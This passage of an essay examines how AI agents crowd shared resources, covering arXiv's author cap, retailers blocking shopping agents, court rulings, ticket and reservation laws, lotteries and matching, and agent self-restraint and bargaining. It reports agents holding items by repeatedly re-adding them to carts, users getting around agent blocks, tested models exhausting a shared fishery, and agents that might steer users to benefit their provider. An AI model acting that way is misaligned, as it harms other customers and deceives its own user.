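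A cap limits how often each person can do something, however much they would pay. On October 1, 2026, arXiv, a free online archive where scientists post papers before peer review, began limiting every submitter to two papers a month and three active at a time. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, explains that before AI there was a practical limit to how fast anyone could write papers, so arXiv's volunteer moderators only had to restrain people who went well above it. Submissions rose from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026. Boboris calls the cap a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation.

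arXiv's complaint is about congestion. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its editorial advisory council, said in a statement quoted by Gault (2026) that a fairly small share of authors were sending many low-quality papers and taking up far more than their share of moderators' time. This could delay other people's papers by days or weeks.

arXiv received a record 42,152 papers in October, the first month of the cap, which was 4% more than in September, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). So the cap didn't reduce the total, but it may still have worked.

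The cap limits how many papers each person can submit, but not how many people submit. Only 21,076 people sending two papers each would be enough to reach October's total. If 300 people had each been sending ten papers a month, the cap would have removed 2,400 papers, or 6% of September's total, and ordinary growth could have hidden the drop. October may also be a busier month than September. In 2024, submissions rose by 18% between the two months, to 24,226, so a rise of 4% might even mean that the cap held submissions down.

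One month of submission totals isn't enough to show whether the cap works, and support tickets and delays matter more than the totals. September's submissions generated almost 9,000 tickets for staff and moderators. If tickets and delays fall while submissions rise, the cap will have worked.

Some authors can get around the cap without breaking it. The astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) points out that it applies to the person who submits a paper, not to every author, and expects members of large collaborations to take turns submitting. A researcher who works alone can't do this. Because the cap counts papers rather than pages, it discourages people from splitting one study into several papers, which arXiv had complained about, but it doesn't address excessive length, as in the 4,000-page letters to German courts.

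Avasthi (2026) objects that arXiv now ties the pace of published science to its volunteers' spare time. A researcher whose agents run analyses overnight may answer a question in days, and even rejected papers count toward the two-paper limit. The limit does hold back productive researchers, though they can still post a third paper on another site. But removing it wouldn't give the volunteers more time, so honest authors would still have to wait while the volunteers worked through other people's papers.

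A cap is more restrictive when more people have a good reason to exceed it. Hardly anyone needs three restaurant tables on the same night, but someone looking for a first job may need to send a hundred applications. A gentler cap limits only a signal of special interest, so an agent could send a thousand applications but would have to choose which few carry the signal. Since 2006, the American Economic Association has let each new economist on the job market tell two employers that they are especially interested. In an experiment on a Korean dating site, Soohyung Lee and Muriel Niederle gave users a few virtual roses to attach to their proposals, and people were substantially more likely to accept a proposal with a rose.

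### Keeping agents out

A site can also refuse to deal with agents. Since February 2026, eBay's terms have banned buy-for-me agents, bots that run on language models, and "any end-to-end flow that attempts to place orders without human review" unless eBay gives permission (PYMNTS, *eBay Blocks Use of AI ‘Buy-For-Me’ Agents*). In November it began blocking some agents from browsing as well. *eBay restricts third-party AI agents, including Meta’s Muse* (Apetrei, 2026) describes a user who had received a daily list of watches for sale until Muse lost access. eBay says it still permits some searching and browsing with AI.

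Other companies vary in how much access they give outside agents. Amazon blocks them completely, Target lets them browse in some cases, and Shopify has opened a catalog of a billion listings to them. Amazon says it banned Muse as a safety risk, but it also has its own AI shopping tools, and Mousicos (2026), in *Agentic AI*, suggests they could be the reason for the ban. An owner's reason for keeping agents out may therefore have little to do with protecting other customers.

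A narrower rule is sometimes enough. In October, The Verge found that Muse could hold an item on The RealReal, a secondhand designer site, by repeatedly adding it to a user's cart. This is the same problem as in the restaurant town. The RealReal updated its bot defenses after the report. A site could limit how long anyone can hold an item and still let agents read its listings, since reading them takes nothing from other shoppers.

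Blocking agents also requires recognizing them. *Thanks to AI assistants* (Gazetteer SF, 2026) describes what happened when Alex Wennerberg, a software engineer, tried out the agent Instinct. More than 20 new listings appeared on his eBay account so quickly that eBay assumed someone had hacked it, removed the listings and locked the account. Some users still find ways around the blocks. If the agents that identify themselves are the easiest to stop, a ban most affects the users and companies that follow the rules.

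American courts have so far been reluctant to help sites keep agents out. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025 over Comet, a browser with an agent that shops for its user, and won a temporary ban in March 2026. A federal appeals court lifted the ban in August, saying it "would impair consumer choice", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026).

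The decision depended on how Comet works. 杨 (2026), in *美国法院撤销智能体访问禁令 或为代理式AI创新松绑*, explains that the agent runs in the user's own browser, sends screenshots to Perplexity and receives instructions back, so Perplexity's servers never connect to Amazon's. The court concluded that the user was the one visiting Amazon, and that Amazon would probably lose its claim under computer hacking law. A court might rule differently on an agent that visited Amazon from its provider's servers. The ruling also doesn't require Amazon to make its site work for agents, and Amazon barred Muse the following month.

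Legislators have passed laws against bots in markets where bots had already angered people. The US BOTS Act of 2016 makes it illegal to bypass the technical controls that ticket sellers use to enforce purchase limits or queue order. Sellers choose the limits, and the law doesn't ban automation itself, so an agent that waits its turn and stays within the purchase limit doesn't violate it. The law has been hard to enforce. The Federal Trade Commission brought its first cases in January 2021, more than four years after Congress passed the law.

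New York's restaurant reservation law, signed in December 2024, forbids services from listing or selling a restaurant's tables without a written agreement with the restaurant. This removes much of the profit in hoarding tables for resale. The law doesn't obviously cover a diner's own agent that holds three tables and sells none, although that agent leaves just as many seats empty as a reseller would.

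These laws barely restrict ordinary customers' freedom, because they only support rules that sellers have already chosen or agreed to. They offer no protection if the seller is happy with the bots. For example, a band whose tickets sell out in one minute gets its money whether fans or resellers bought them.

### Draws, batches and matching

Selling to whoever comes first rewards speed. Budish and colleagues proposed that stock exchanges remove this reward by handling orders in batches, treating all orders that arrive within a short period alike. A restaurant such as Julius' Castle could do something similar by accepting requests for a whole day and then drawing names. An agent that asked in the first second would then have no advantage over a person who asked after work.

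A random draw still rewards people for submitting more entries unless each person can enter only once. With unlimited entries, it becomes Tullock's contest, and people may spend most of the prize's value on entering.

Limiting people to one entry requires knowing who they are. Shahidi and colleagues note that requiring a login is imperfect because someone who loses one account can open another. They also describe a system from the World Foundation that scans people's irises to prove that each user is a different human. That would be excessive for a dinner reservation. A restaurant could instead require one phone number per booking and check the name at the door, which would make cheating tedious but not impossible.

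A draw also allocates tables regardless of how much people want them. Suppose 50 parties want 25 tables, and half of them value a table at $60 and half at $20. A draw produces $1,000 of value on average. At a price of $30, only the parties who value a table at $60 would buy one, which produces $1,500. If entering is free, agents may also enter their users in every draw in town. With 500 entrants instead of 50, a couple who really want to go see their chance fall from one in two to one in 20.

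A matching procedure solves both problems by asking people what they want most. In the deferred acceptance method, which David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published in 1962, each party would submit a single list of restaurants in order of preference. The procedure then works as follows:

1. Each party applies to its first choice.
2. Each restaurant provisionally keeps as many parties as it has tables for, choosing by lottery number, and rejects the rest.
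3. Each rejected party applies to the next restaurant on its list, and restaurants drop a party they were keeping if one with a better number applies.
4. When no party has anywhere left to apply, the bookings become final.

Under this procedure, no party can do better by lying about its preferences. In the restaurant town, all 300 parties would get one of the 400 tables as long as they listed enough restaurants, and none would hold a spare. American hospitals have long used a related procedure to hire new doctors.

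Such methods are rare elsewhere, probably because ranking hundreds of options is tedious, but agents could do the ranking. Shahidi and colleagues cite an experiment by Rusak and colleagues in which people doing small online jobs described, in ordinary language, the work they liked. A language model then ranked a large set of jobs for them more accurately than they had ranked a smaller set themselves.

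The procedure coordinates the parties using only each party's list. But all the restaurants would have to join, and diners would have to choose by a deadline. People who like to decide at the last minute would lose that option, which they had used their agents to get. The town could keep some tables out of the match for them.

### Restraint built into the agent

Agents could also take less voluntarily. In its January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic tells Claude to be honest and considerate toward people it isn't working for, such as the other side in a negotiation, without representing their interests. It also tells Claude to treat widespread harm as worse than contained harm. Because many people send Claude similar messages, Anthropic wants it to think of its responses as policies, and suggests that it ask what principles it would want other agents in its situation to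 follow.

However, Anthropic also wants Claude to consider whether a harm would happen without its help. In the restaurant town with 150 agents, another agent takes any table Claude gives up, which is a reason for Claude to keep it. An agent could follow the constitution carefully and still not know how many tables to hold.

In its first Model Spec, published in May 2024, OpenAI told its models to consider benefits and harms to a broad range of people, including the general public. In 2025 it added rules saying that agents should stay within limits agreed with the user, including limits on side effects such as spending money or sharing data. These limits mostly cover side effects that the user would care about.

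Giorgio Piatti, Zhijing Jin and colleagues tested whether agents can restrain themselves in GovSim, a simulation they published in 2024. In one version, five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents decide how much to catch, and the remaining fish then double, up to 100 tons. If each agent catches 10 tons a month, the 50 tons left are enough to refill the lake, so each can catch 120 tons over a year. If each catches 20 tons in the first month, the lake is empty and nobody catches anything more.

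Most of the 15 models that Piatti and colleagues tested emptied the lake or ruined a similar resource, and even the best model kept it going for the full 12 months in fewer than 54% of runs. When the researchers reminded the agents what would happen if everyone took more than a certain amount, groups kept their resource going for significantly longer.

The reminder encouraged moral thinking, but it also stated the largest amount that everyone could safely take. An agent told that the safe catch is 10 tons has a much easier task than one that can only consider what would happen if everyone did the same. A diner's agent has the harder task, because nobody tells it how many tables the town can spare.

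Those models were from 2024, and later ones have done better. When Pedro Curvo and colleagues repeated the experiments in 2025, larger models sustained the resource with or without the reminder, while smaller ones needed it. But greater ability doesn't guarantee cooperation. In another 2025 study, David Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues had agents choose how much to pay into a common fund, and found that OpenAI's o1 reasoning models contributed less reliably than some non-reasoning models.

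Asking "what if everyone did this?" also works better when the right answer is the same for every agent, as at the lake, than when agents need to split up. In the experiment by Ezaki and colleagues, half the agents have to take one of two roads and half the other. If every copy imagines the others on the left-hand road, they all choose the right-hand road and jam it, much as they did after the traffic warning.

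Restraint can also hurt the agent's own user. In the plumber example, if only one agent cut back to one message, its user would get far fewer replies than the others. Piatti and colleagues found a similar weakness in their lake simulation, where a newcomer that cared only about its own catch made it harder for a cooperative group to keep the fish alive. Customers would probably switch from considerate agents to pushier ones, so the considerate agents would protect fewer and fewer people.

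An agent that holds back for strangers is no longer individually aligned in the strict sense, since it has a goal that its user didn't choose. Someone who pays for an agent may feel cheated to learn that it gave up a table they wanted. A broad duty of loyalty, such as the one Genasci Smith and colleagues propose, might make holding back unlawful unless it included an exception. Lawyers are a possible model, since they work only for their clients but may not lie to the judge or file claims they know to be baseless. Clients accept these limits because the other side's lawyer has to follow the same rules.

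Restraint is easier to keep up if it is conditional on others showing it too. Users could tell their agents to hold only one table, provided other companies' agents do the same, just as Mill's workers would stop after nine hours if everybody did. For this to last, somebody has to check that the other agents comply. Booking platforms are well placed to do so because they see every reservation.

### Letting agents make deals

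Coase thought people could often settle such conflicts by paying one another. Suppose Ana has booked the last table in town in case she wants to go out, and keeping it is worth $10 to her. Ben wants to eat there tonight and values the table at $25. If the rules let Ana keep it, Ben can offer her $17, and both are better off when she accepts. If the rules instead forbid spare bookings without the consent of anyone who needs the table, Ana would have to pay Ben more than $25 to keep it, which is more than it is worth to her. Ben gets the table under either rule, and the rules only affect whether he pays Ana for it.

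This argument, from Coase's *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), assumes that people can make a deal without effort or expense. The trade creates $15 of value, so if finding each other and agreeing on a price takes $10 worth of effort from each of them, they won't bother, and the table stays empty. Coase concluded that rules matter a great deal in practice, because bargaining usually takes a lot of effort or money.

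Agents could change that, because two of them can find each other and agree on a price at a cost of a few cents. Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, argued in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* (2025) that personal agents could let people negotiate over many externalities that today require rules from above. Such deals would restrict freedom very little, because nobody has to accept them. Ana could keep her table if it mattered to her, which a flat ban on spare bookings wouldn't allow.

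Easy communication doesn't make people reveal what they would accept. Ana will want to overstate what the table is worth to her, and Ben will want to understate what it is worth to him. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that in general no bargaining procedure can secure every worthwhile deal between two such people unless an outsider subsidizes it. If each person's value is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100, the best possible procedure leads to a sale only when the buyer values the table at least $25 more than the seller does. That procedure captures 84% of the possible gains, but Ben values the table only $15 more than Ana does, so they would miss out.

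Honest agents would help if they stated their users' true values. But a user who expects this can withhold the information from the agent or lie to it, and an honest agent may still decline to answer.

Paying people to give things up also encourages them to take more. If Ana can sell her spare table for $17, she and everyone else have a reason to hold a spare every night. New York's law was meant to stop this resale business. It would be better to give the right to people who intend to eat, or to the restaurant.

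Large numbers also make bargaining harder. In the restaurant town with 150 agents, 26 diners have to give up their spare tables before any table becomes free for another party. If a family's agent makes all 26 a fair offer and each independently has a 95% chance of accepting, the chance that all of them accept is only 26%. Some would also hold out for more money once they realized the deal depended on them. If several families were waiting, each would hope another family would pay. Agents can send the offers in a second, but they can't remove the reasons for holding out or letting others pay.

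Families without an agent might not take part in the bargaining. The 150 agents could share out the town's 400 tables among themselves and change nothing for the other 150 parties. For some harms, no agent could represent the victim. A programmer who will hit an undocumented bug next year, for example, doesn't yet know there is anything to bargain over.

In *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, Stocker and Lehr (2025) worry that people with more computing power, data and skill will have better agents and win better terms. They also point out that an agent may serve its provider or an advertiser without telling its user. For example, Ben's agent might advise him to pay $24 because its provider takes a share of the price.

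Bargaining is more promising when only a few parties are involved. A restaurant can set terms for each booking without an agreement among all its diners. Most agent traffic to shops comes from Meta and OpenAI, so a booking platform could probably cover most agents by reaching agreements with those two companies. eBay says it is already talking to potential partners about how outside agents could use its site. Such an agreement could limit spare bookings or repeated requests without involving millions of users. But each company would bargain for its own business, and a diner without an agent would have to rely on the restaurant to keep some tables back.
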